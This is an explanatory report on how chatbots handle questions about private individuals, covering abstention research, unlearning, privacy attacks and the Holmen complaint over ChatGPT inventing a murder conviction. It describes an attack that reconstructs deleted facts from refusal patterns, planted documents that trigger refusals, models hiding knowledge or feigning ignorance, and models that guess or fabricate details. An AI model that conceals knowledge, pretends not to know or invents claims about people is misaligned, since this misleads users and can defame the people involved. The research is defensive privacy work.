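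One study tested what a language model could recall about players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The study counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Inside the model, one signal came on almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones, and both worked for all four kinds of subject. For example, "Michael Jordan" switched on the first signal, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" switched on the second.

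The researchers then changed the strength of the signals. Boosting the "unknown" signal made the smallest chat model, with 2 billion parameters, decline nearly every question, and removing it made the model decline far less often. Boosting the "known" signal had a weaker effect, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The signals work partly by controlling attention. The "unknown" signal makes later parts of the model draw less on the name, so they retrieve fewer facts about that person. Larger models showed the same pattern less strongly.

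Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, has a related mechanism. Its signals for "can't answer" are on by default, and signals for a familiar name or topic suppress them. This can cause errors when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher.

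An unfamiliar name gives a private individual some protection, because the model declines to answer by default. People with a little public exposure may be worse off. A local official who appears in a few news stories might be familiar enough to suppress this default but not well enough documented for the model to answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues discarded partly known names, so their clean separation between known and unknown names gives little information about this group.

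Recognition also depends on the name rather than on which person the owner is asking about. If a novelist called Nora Miller is in the corpus, a "known" signal would correctly indicate that the model has facts about someone with that name, but it would not show that the owner means somebody else. In Wang and Song's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna made errors about celebrities' namesakes only when it recognised the celebrity, which fits this account.

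Ferrando and colleagues also searched for signals that appear shortly before a wrong answer. They tested the best one, from an early Gemma chat model, on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It ranked the two correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same signal was strongest in passages such as one about a fire whose cause investigators were still looking for and one about a patient whose condition "was not disclosed".

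The signal came on both for the cause of the fire, which nobody yet knew, and for the patient's condition, which somebody knew but had not made public. A few examples from one small model can't prove that no signal separates the two cases, but this one apparently does not. If it came on for a question about Miller's conviction, it would not indicate whether there had never been a conviction or a court had sealed the record.

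### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to abstain. One method is to ask it many questions with known answers, then train it to answer "I don't know" to the ones it gets wrong. Ferrando and colleagues cite a report by Gemma 2's developers that similar training examples made the model more factual.

The signals for known and unknown names came from Gemma 2 before this training, yet they controlled when the chat version declined to answer. This suggests that the training taught the model to use a distinction it had already learned. If so, the model would decline questions about names it doesn't recognise, but still make the same mistakes when it wrongly recognises one.

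AbstentionBench tests the result further. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer and some rested on a false premise. Others lacked an essential detail, such as the weight of a dog whose drug dose had to be worked out from an amount per kilogram. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

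The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, as the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how each stage of training affected abstention in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage. Training on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers, mostly improved abstention. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made it worse. On questions whose context lacked essential details, however, training as a whole reduced abstention, mostly in the first stage. A question about Miller with uninformative search results is closest to this kind.

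In the best-known result, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, often made up the missing detail and then solved the problem correctly with it. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

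These findings are what Kalai and colleagues would expect if training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for "I don't know". The comparison with the original models provides strong evidence about the two models tested. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. All the models are now old. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

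Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user doesn't normally see, described the situations in which they should abstain. Unnecessary abstention increased little. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt improves the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty, but it may still be useful to a developer who wants fewer invented claims about private individuals.

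### How often current models guess

A newer test shows much lower guessing rates for some models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores models from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and declining to answer carries no penalty. When the first version came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though the revised test dropped questions that had become too easy.

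Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

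Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score but is not the most cautious model. It answers 79% of the questions correctly. If its score of 67 is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. Its high score comes from broad knowledge, which helps little with Miller, about whom no model has any information, so the owner should care more about the hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, so a model can be cautious without having much knowledge.

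Even the hallucination rate may not carry over to questions about people. The test covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, took its questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. A model has a lot of related material to guess from when asked about an obscure point of tax law, so it might guess more readily than it would about an unfamiliar name. If the name seems familiar, though, the model might guess more readily about the person than about the tax law.

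OpenAI's PersonQA contains questions about people, but the answers are marked against publicly available facts, so everyone in it has some public record. Most tests in this field have the same problem, because researchers need to know the right answer to mark the model's, and right answers are easiest to find for people and things with entries in Wikipedia or Wikidata. SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia and Ferrando's names from Wikidata. How well documented people are therefore affects both whether they are in the test and how well the methods work, so the results cannot simply be applied to everybody else.

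A fair test would need private individuals who agree to take part and can check the answers themselves, like the 30 volunteers that Chen and colleagues recruited for their profiling study. It should include people who share a name with somebody famous, people who share a name with another private individual, and people with nothing online. It should count false statements separately for each group, because a method could do well on average and still fail badly for one group.

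### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

Stated confidence, agreement and entropy all need a cut-off, and conformal methods provide a way to set one with a statistical guarantee. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps wrong answers within a chosen limit. With a limit of 5% and 999 questions, at most 49 answers can be wrong, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5%. The probability that the model answers a new question from the same mix wrongly is then at most 5%. Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied this approach to abstention in language models in 2024.

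The method is attractive because it works with any score, even a poor one, which just makes the model abstain more often. But the guarantee is an average over all the questions. Suppose that 95% of the questions are about public figures and 5% are about private individuals. If the model gives wrong answers to 1% of the first group and 81% of the second, the overall rate is exactly 5%, and the guarantee still holds.

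A developer could set a separate cut-off for private individuals, but would need verified answers about enough of them. With 30 volunteers and one question each, a single wrong answer would exceed the 5% limit, because (1 + 1)/(30 + 1) is about 6.5%. The cut-off would therefore have to be high enough to prevent any wrong answers among the 30. The software would also need to detect when a question is about a private individual, which is difficult when the person has a famous namesake.

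### Checking whether the evidence is enough

Before a chatbot answers from search results, the software can use a second prompt to check whether they contain enough information to answer the question. If they don't, the model searches again or abstains. For the owner's question, three web pages about bookkeeping in Miller's town would rightly fail this check.

A check that looks only for a statement about someone named Nora Miller would pass a report that a different Nora Miller committed fraud. It might fail an empty result from a complete court register because no sentence answers the question, even though the missing entry is good evidence. The check would handle both cases better if it also tested whether the page was about the right person and whether the source would have listed a conviction.

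In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) applied a check of this kind to 20,092 claims. They had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and moving on to the subjects that each article mentioned. They then split a sample of the articles into separate claims, and a second model compared each claim with Wikipedia or a selection of other websites. The second model labelled each claim as supported, refuted or, if the evidence did not settle it, insufficient.

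In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. Saeed and Razniewski stress that "insufficient" does not mean false. For example, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims in an article about a computing society's annual meeting and did not have enough evidence to judge the other six. Other websites supported five of those six.

A claim marked "insufficient" may be true or false. The share of all claims that are false could therefore range from 1.2%, if every unsettled claim is true, to nearly 32%, if every one is false. These are worst-case bounds like Manski's. Narrowing them would require assuming that unsettled claims are false about as often as settled ones, which would put the total at around 2%. This missing-at-random assumption looks optimistic because obscure subjects are harder to check, and a model also has less information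 about them, so it may invent more.

The results for different subjects could reflect either knowledge or invention. The evidence was insufficient to judge 4% of claims about subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush and 43% of claims about subjects six links away, while the share of refuted claims never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski take this as a sign that the model's knowledge extends beyond the evidence, and describe its main failure as "silence, not error". But a model that invented more facts as subjects became more obscure would produce much the same figures if nobody had published anything to refute them. They acknowledge elsewhere that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention.

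Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of the subjects the model wrote about. Nearly every claim about Miller would be insufficient, including a true one about her job and an invented one about a fraud trial. Under the rule, a chatbot should neither assert nor deny such claims. The rule also applies to gaps in what a model writes. The model wrote each article in a single attempt, and Saeed and Razniewski point out that it may still contain a fact missing from the article.

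Namesakes are a weak point here too. The evidence search used only the subject's name, so that a false article could not influence the evidence used to check it. For a common name, this search could return pages about several people. Saeed and Razniewski warn that different places called Dresden may merge into one article. They do not intend the project for profiling individuals, and they removed private information where they detected it, so the project does not directly measure how often an article combines two people.

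### Looking at a question from several sides

A method called aspect-based causal abstention tries to catch errors that a model repeats every time. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, illustrate it with the question "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" Several leading models answered "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel. If a prompt asks about the cathedral's history, a model may instead bring up real bell ringers, and it becomes clear that the question has no single answer. The method works as follows:

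1. Two agents, both run by the language model, propose and criticise aspects from which to consider the question, such as history or literature. They give each aspect a weight.
2. For each aspect, the model writes several lines of reasoning and several answers.
3. The software estimates how far to trust each aspect, using the probabilities that the model gave to its answers. It corrects for the fact that some lines of reasoning come up more often than others.
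4. If the answers from different aspects conflict, the model abstains and explains the conflict. If they mostly amount to "I don't know", it abstains for lack of knowledge. Otherwise it combines them.

For Miller, an aspect about sport might lead the model to describe the swimmer, and one about literature the novelist. The conflict would show the owner that the name is ambiguous, even if ten ordinary answers had all described the novelist. Comparing answers would not help if the model had facts about only one Nora Miller and described her for every aspect. The answers would still omit the bookkeeper, because the model can only compare what it has learned.

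Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with others on several sets of general questions. With GPT-4.1, the models abstained correctly on these shares of the unanswerable questions:

| Method | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | AbstainQA (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 47.6% | 27.6% | 42.0% |
| Self-consistency (repeated answers) | 50.0% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
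| SelfCheckGPT | 56.0% | 30.8% | 57.4% |
| Aspect-based causal abstention | 96.4% | 38.5% | 52.2% |

The improvement on TruthfulQA is very large, perhaps because many of its questions resemble the one about the bell ringer, where one popular answer hides others. AVeriTeC is closer to the owner's question, since it consists of claims to fact-check, and the unanswerable ones have too little evidence or conflicting evidence. Even the best method in the table gave a definite verdict on more than 60% of the AVeriTeC claims on which it should have abstained. On the academic questions, the new method did worse than SelfCheckGPT.

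Unlike the other methods, aspect-based abstention gives a reason for abstaining, such as conflicting evidence or a lack of knowledge. The distinction matters to the owner because a conflict might mean that two women share a name. But even when the model correctly abstained on AVeriTeC claims, it sometimes gave the wrong reason, mistaking conflicting evidence for missing evidence in 14.3% of cases and missing evidence for conflicting evidence in 18.7%. Even a correct label describes only what the model has learned, so "lack of knowledge" would cover both a conviction that never happened and one that a court had sealed.

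### A measure of the model, not of the source

All of these methods estimate whether the model knows the answer or whether a supplied text contains it. None explains why a source is silent or estimates how probable that silence would be if Miller had a conviction. In the earlier example, an empty result from the court register was much stronger evidence against a conviction than an empty web search, but it was weaker if half of the register's entries had been secretly removed. In all three cases the model has read nothing about a conviction, so its confidence, its entropy and its recognition of the name could be the same.

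Better uncertainty estimates would not close this gap, because the missing information is about the source. A model could look up some of that information and take it into account, but the methods above do not prompt it to.

The best reply is that most questions do not require a model to work out why sources are silent. If the owner asks for Miller's birthday, home town or former employer and the model doesn't have the answer, "I don't know" is correct whatever the reason. Working out the reason would take time and could do harm, for instance if the chatbot speculated that a court had sealed something. Abstaining also prevents the worst error, an invented crime. Some current models still guess about half the time when they lack an answer, so a developer could reasonably fix that first.

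This reply is convincing for questions that ask for a particular detail, because silence about Miller's birthday hardly favours one date over another. It is less convincing for yes/no questions about events that a source tries to list completely. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 9,712 applicants with no entry in the register had a conviction. A chatbot that answered "I can't tell" about all of them would never make a false statement, but it would withhold good evidence that nearly all of them had no conviction.

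## Tests of what refusals reveal about deleted or restricted information

A chatbot that says "I can't tell" about every applicant reveals nothing about any of them. But if it declines only where somebody has deleted or restricted something, the answers it doesn't give are missing not at random (MNAR), because whether it answers depends on the fact it is withholding. Anyone who notices the pattern can use it to find what is missing.

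Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a clinical assistant that developers have altered to no longer connect a patient with HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions normally and declines only when asked about this patient and HIV, the refusal reveals the connection even though the assistant never mentions the treatment.

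Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients receive HIV treatment, and that an assistant declines to discuss the subject for all 20 and, for unrelated reasons, for 49 of the other 980. A refusal then raises the probability that a patient is receiving the treatment from 2% to 29% (20 out of 69). An ordinary answer lowers it to zero, so it also reveals the patient's status. A filter that blocks only certain people's names has the same weakness, as does a search notice that appears only after a delisting.

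### Finding what a model was made to forget

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen information, which saves the developer from training a new model without it. Many methods train the model to refuse questions about that information while still answering others.

Au and colleagues tested three such methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) train the model away from the replies it should forget. LUNAR instead redirects the model's internal activity, so that a forgotten question produces much the same pattern as one the model cannot answer. The researchers applied each method to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks: TOFU, which contains questions about invented authors; PISTOL, which tests relations between pairs of entities; and DUSK, in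 which the facts to forget overlap with facts to keep.

In each main test, the model had to forget some questions about one randomly chosen entity or pair. The simulated attacker could see only the model's written replies and the questions the model was still supposed to answer, in which the forgotten entity also appeared. The attacker did not have the forgotten questions or the original model.

The attack identified the right entity every time. It also reconstructed most of the forgotten questions:

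| Benchmark | Forgotten questions that the attack reconstructed | Reconstructed questions that were really forgotten ones |
|---|---|---|
| PISTOL | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 87% | 58% |
| DUSK | 86% | 68% |

The last column shows that between 32% and 42% of the reconstructed questions were false alarms, which the model refused although nobody had tried to make it forget them. An attacker who used this method on a patient might correctly infer HIV treatment, but might also infer a psychiatric diagnosis that the patient never had.

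The attack still worked when models hid the answers more thoroughly. On PISTOL, models treated with NPO produced none of the words in the forgotten answers, yet the attack reconstructed 96% of the questions. Au and colleagues therefore distinguish between leaking the content of a deleted fact, which is the only kind of leak that standard unlearning tests check, and leaking which fact somebody wanted to delete.

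The attack's results also varied by method. LUNAR's refusals were narrower, so the attack found only 78% of the forgotten questions, but 80% of its reconstructions were correct. With DPO and NPO, it found 97% and 94% of the forgotten questions, and 59% and 53% of its reconstructions were correct. Refusing more broadly creates more false alarms, but Au and colleagues point out that it also makes the model less useful and may still leave a detectable boundary. They also doubt that varying the wording of refusals would help much, since an attacker can combine evidence from many replies.

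It is unclear how well this attack would work against a commercial chatbot. The study did not test any deployed system, and its models are small by current standards. One entity had been deleted from each model, or two in some additional tests. When there were two, the attack always ranked both at the top, but it identified the correct number of deletions in only 26 of 36 runs. A deployed model might have thousands of deletions and many other reasons to refuse. Its provider might also notice somebody asking hundreds or thousands of similar questions.

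The attacker also needed a list of questions about people the model still had information on. Au and colleagues expect the search to be much harder if the person never appears in the remaining data. This would help someone like Nora Miller if a developer removed everything about her. A local official whose job is public but whose illness is private would be easier to find.

A model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to deletion. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that documents planted in a search system can make a model refuse harmless questions.

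### Whether the information is gone or only hidden

A refusal does not show whether the model still holds the information. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) surveys ways to protect documents and states that a refusal rate measures how well a system follows its policy, not whether anyone has erased the knowledge.

A model sometimes reveals withheld information when someone asks in a different way. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, put equivalent questions to several families of multilingual models in different languages and scripts. How much a model appeared to have forgotten varied substantially with the language. A model that declines to discuss Miller's conviction in English might therefore still describe it in another language. Even if it didn't, differences between its replies in the two languages could suggest that someone had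 tried to remove the information.

Developers can examine a model's internal activity. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gives a model a multiple-choice question and uses this activity to identify which answer it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method identified the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 70% to 87%, against 25% by chance. When a model hid an answer it had learned, recognition stayed high. After unlearning had removed the knowledge, recognition fell to the level seen for questions the model had never been able to answer. A developer could use this method to check whether a deletion had worked, but the firm's owner has no access to a commercial model's internal activity.

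Detecting concealment from the outside is harder. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models that were hiding knowledge. The classifiers beat human evaluators on smaller models but did no better than chance on any model with more than 70 billion parameters.

A model can also refuse by saying "I don't know." *Refusal Steering* (2025) includes "Feigned Ignorance/Amnesia" in its list of refusal types, for replies that falsely claim ignorance of well-established facts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that the same main pattern of internal activity underlies declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety reasons, and that features specific to each reason emerge sharply only in the model's final layers.

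The opposite mistake is to assume that a system is withholding a fact when it has failed to find it. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants that store a person's memories would keep protected facts from people who shouldn't receive them. When the assistants did not reveal a protected fact, it was because they did not have it, not because they applied a permission. With one search method, the conversation containing the fact was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the 73 questions. Better search could therefore make such an assistant less private.

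### Refusals that contain the secret

Sometimes a refusal reveals the protected information itself. A chatbot might reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss Nora Miller's 2019 conviction for fraud."

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, found that models can reveal protected information while refusing to disclose it. They tested models that handled trade documents containing protected details, such as the identity of the company receiving the goods. The models had these details in their input, along with an instruction to protect them, and then received requests designed to extract them. The final answer revealed a protected value in 52 of 895 trials. In 27 of those, the model quoted the value while declining the request, and in the other 25 it complied.

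The overall leak rate was about 6%, and three of the nine model configurations never leaked anything. The rate is weak evidence of how often models have protected information to leak, because Lee and Lee gave them that information every time. But counting refusals can overstate how well a system protects people. A test that scored every refusal as a success would have missed more than half of the leaks.

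A safer approach is to remove the protected fields before the model reads the document. When Lee and Lee relied on an instruction alone, protected values reached the model in all 105 test cases, but none did when software first removed the named fields. In another test with live models, protected values appeared in 61 of 439 answers when the system relied on an instruction, and in none after software removed the fields.

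However, the software could remove only information in labelled fields. In seven harder cases, the protected value was elsewhere, such as in a free-text remark, and it reached the model every time. Most information about people is in ordinary prose, so a newspaper article about Miller would be more like those seven cases than the 105.

Removing the information also fails to solve the earlier problem. A model that never received Miller's conviction can't quote it, but the system around the model may still reply differently when it has removed something.

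### One reply for every kind of silence

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, set out to make deleted knowledge easier for a model's own software to recognise. They argue that existing ways of deleting knowledge often leave a model producing gibberish or hallucinations, while methods that only block the answer leave the knowledge inside. They use a quantity called free energy:

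E = −T × ln(Σ e^(z/T))

Here z is the score the model gives to each possible next token, Σ is the sum over all of them, and T is a constant. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and T is 1. Scores of 10 and 0, which strongly favor one token, give an energy of about −10. Scores of 1 and 0, which favor it only slightly, give an energy of about −1.3. Low energy therefore suggests a confident answer, and high energy suggests a nearly random choice of words.

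Yang and colleagues' method trains the model to have high energy on the deleted material, then refuses questions whose energy is above a threshold. They report average improvements over earlier methods of about 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models.

This seems to conflict with the advice of Au and colleagues, who want outsiders to be unable to tell deleted questions from ordinary ones. The two aims are compatible if the system can recognise a deletion internally without showing it in the reply. For example, if questions about people the model never learned about also have high energy, they would trigger the same refusal, making the deleted people harder to identify.

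He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose a system for AI assistants with long-term memories that separates the internal reason from the reply. It keeps several reasons for silence apart, three of which matter here:

| Internal result | What it could mean for Miller | Informative reply | Reply when the existence of a record is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The system has no relevant record | "I have no record of that." | "I can't say whether I have such a record." |
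| Unavailable | Somebody has sealed, erased or lost a record the answer depends on | "A record I would need is unavailable." | "I can't say whether I have such a record." |
| Withheld | There is a record, but the owner may not see it | "You don't have access to that record." | "I can't say whether I have such a record." |

The third column creates what He and Yu call an existence side channel, because the type of refusal reveals whether a record exists. For example, "You don't have access" confirms that there is a record. Under their rule, if a policy makes the existence of a record secret, an unauthorised reader must get the same reply for all these results. The system still keeps a protected log of the real reason, so an auditor could check whether it withheld information properly. Permissions depend on who is asking and why, so the system could show Miller her own record while giving the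 owner the uniform reply.

So far there is little evidence about how well this works. He and Yu tested their software on 24 cases they had written by hand. It blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and passed all five that it should have allowed. The tests involved no language model and did not establish that the replies would look the same to an outsider. The guarantee also doesn't cover other channels, such as debugging logs.

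The rule fails if the assistant still gives a definite "no" about some people. Suppose that 600 of the hospital's 980 untreated patients have a note saying that they do not receive HIV treatment, and that the assistant may share such notes. It gives the uniform reply about the other 400 patients, including the 20 who do receive treatment. After a uniform reply, the probability that a patient receives HIV treatment is then 20 out of 400, or 5%, compared with 2% before the reply. To reveal nothing, the assistant would have to give the same reply about all 1,000 patients, including the 600 with notes.

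### Neither confirm nor deny

American government agencies have used a similar rule for about 50 years. In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response.

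Agencies also use it to protect private people. If the FBI confirmed that it had an investigative file on Miller, that would suggest she had been under suspicion, even if the file's contents remained secret. The FBI can therefore refuse to say whether it has one. This protects people with a file only if the FBI gives the same response about people without one.

A Glomar response is honest because the agency openly declines to answer. A chatbot that always replied "I have no record of a conviction" would be equally uniform, but it would be lying whenever it withheld a record. "I can't say whether I have such a record" is true whether or not it has one. An owner who doesn't know that the chatbot says this about everyone may still find it evasive, and might hold it against Miller. The chatbot could partly avoid this by adding that it gives the same reply about every private individual.

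Someone who receives a Glomar response can challenge it in court, but a chatbot's user normally has no comparable way to find out whether a refusal was justified. In Phillippi's case, a federal appeals court ruled in 1976 that the CIA had to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could not confirm or deny that the records existed.

The uniform reply also makes the chatbot less useful. Applicants without a conviction would lose the evidence in their favour that an empty court register provides. Some employers might then use race or other characteristics to guess who has a conviction, as they apparently did under "ban the box" laws.

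Users would also find it harder to notice mistakes, because the reply would be the same whether the system worked correctly, a search failed, or a filter blocked the wrong person. Only someone with access to the internal log could tell the difference.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for a patient's HIV treatment, since a stranger rarely has a good reason to learn about it and even a small leak can do serious harm. They are harder to justify for an open court register, which exists partly so that the public can check it. A chatbot that refused to say what an open register contains would protect few secrets, because the owner could search the register directly. For sealed cases, the register would have to follow the rule too, since even a careful chatbot could not undo what a "record sealed" notice reveals.

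### When missing data makes people safer

Missing information can also protect people. In *Privacy Amplification by Missing Data*, Roburin, Pinot and Scornet (2026) prove this for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's data.

Suppose that a hospital publishes the number of its patients who receive HIV treatment. Someone who already had the details of every patient except one could work out whether that patient was included. To prevent this, the hospital can add a small random number to the count before publishing it. An analysis A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and for any set of possible results S:

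P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, changing one person's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. A δ above 0 allows a small chance that this limit fails.

Now suppose that some patients' records are missing from the data. A result cannot depend on the contents of a record that the analysis never received. Let p be the probability that at least part of a given person's record is present. Roburin and colleagues prove that the analysis then satisfies differential privacy with stronger values, ε′ and δ′:

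ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, the formula gives:

| Chance that any of the person's record is present | ε′ | How much more likely one record can make a result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.72 times |
| 60% | 0.71 | 2.03 times |
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.17 times |

The first row gives no extra protection, because part of everyone's record is always present. No general guarantee can do better, since an analysis might use only a column that never has gaps. But Roburin and colleagues prove that partial gaps do add protection for many common calculations, such as averages and histograms. If at most half of each person's fields are present and every field has the same influence on the result, ε falls by at least half. This assumes that the hospital adds as much noise as it would for complete data.

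The proof covers data that are missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR). It does not cover data that are missing not at random (MNAR), because it requires each person's whole record to be equally likely to be missing, which MAR guarantees and MNAR does not.

Suppose that the hospital's data has only one column, which records whether a patient receives HIV treatment, and that exactly the treated patients leave it blank. A noisy count of the blanks is then also a noisy count of treated patients, so the missing answers give those patients no additional protection.

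Roburin and colleagues also assume that one person's gaps are independent of another's. They warn that connected gaps could weaken privacy instead of strengthening it, because the pattern of gaps might contain information.

The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a chatbot that refuses only where somebody has deleted a fact. The chatbot's refusals depend on the missing information, and anyone who asks can see each one, while the hospital publishes only a total with noise added.

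## Complaints, name filters and provider tests: evidence from deployed systems

Much of the public evidence about how deployed chatbots treat private people comes from users who asked about themselves and complained about the answer.

### A conviction that never happened

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. In its complaint, the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) describes him as a "regular person" who has never held public office, attracted public attention or faced a criminal charge. ChatGPT answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020. According to the reply, a court had convicted Holmen of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

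None of this happened, but the reply gave the right home town, the right number of sons and nearly the right age gap between them. A neighbour who recognised these details might have believed the rest.

In some other cases, the source of the error is easier to see. Microsoft's Copilot presented the court reporter Martin Bernklau as having committed crimes he had only reported on, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. ChatGPT listed Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, among those guilty of bribery at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. His lawyers say he reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). Both men had a real connection to the crimes, but the chatbots gave them the wrong role. By contrast, when noyb searched newspaper archives, it found nothing linking Holmen's name to a murder.

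Kalai and colleagues' theory explains why a model would invent something about a person it had little text about, but not why it would invent a murder. One possible reason is that newspapers seldom write about people with no public role unless something unusual, often terrible, has happened. A model that imitates news text may therefore continue the biography of an unknown Norwegian with a crime. The reply introduced Holmen as someone who "gained attention due to a tragic event", which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

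Holmen had made several other searches that day, including one for his brother, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. They produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect", and noyb accepts that they could have influenced the answer. It has published a screenshot of the answer but not the whole conversation. If Holmen had mentioned his sons earlier in the conversation, the true details in the answer would not show that the model had learned anything about him in training.

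The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots after the complaint, and none of them repeated the story. This is weak evidence against Holmen's account, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT since August 2024 and the attempt would probably have failed whether or not the older version had produced the story. noyb claims that the answer also appeared in other users' accounts, but it has not shared evidence of this. The complaint provides better support by giving the regulator a permanent link to the conversation, and OpenAI's public statement attributed the answer to an earlier version of ChatGPT instead of denying it. It is therefore fairly certain that ChatGPT produced the story, but not that the question alone would have been enough to prompt it.

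### Accuracy and erasure

The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which Norway also applies. Article 5(1)(d) requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can also ask an organisation what data it has about them and, in some circumstances, demand that it erase the data.

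noyb asked the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and adjust its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of his data, and suggested a fine. Holmen had already contacted OpenAI himself and received what the complaint calls a template answer. OpenAI later stated publicly that it was reviewing the complaint and that ChatGPT could now search the web, which made it more accurate. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it searched for information about him.

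Search may help some people less than others. A search for Holmen today can find news reports explaining that the story was false, but a search for Nora Miller would return almost nothing about her, and a model might still invent an answer.

The duties of accuracy and erasure are also hard to apply to a language model. A company can correct a wrong entry in a customer database, but heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains that a chatbot can give false information about somebody even if that information is not stored anywhere. The murder story may not have existed until ChatGPT wrote it. Erasing Holmen's home town and other true details from the corpus would not have prevented the story, because a model with less information about a person has more to invent. Holmen was so obscure that the accurate reply would have been that ChatGPT did not know who he was.

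noyb had met a similar problem in April 2024, when it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI argued that it could not correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts. noyb objects that blocking merely hides false data that remains in the system, where the GDPR still applies. Blocking would nevertheless stop most of the harm to a person's reputation, since other people would no longer see the false statement.

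Neither complaint had led to a decision when noyb last updated its records. In Holmen's case, noyb had argued that the Norwegian regulator was competent to handle the complaint, describing OpenAI's Irish office as a small outpost, mostly for sales, with no real power over ChatGPT. But the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. The complaint was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing, and noyb's public log had no entry after June 2025. The birth-date complaint went from Austria to Ireland and was still pending after 19 months, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

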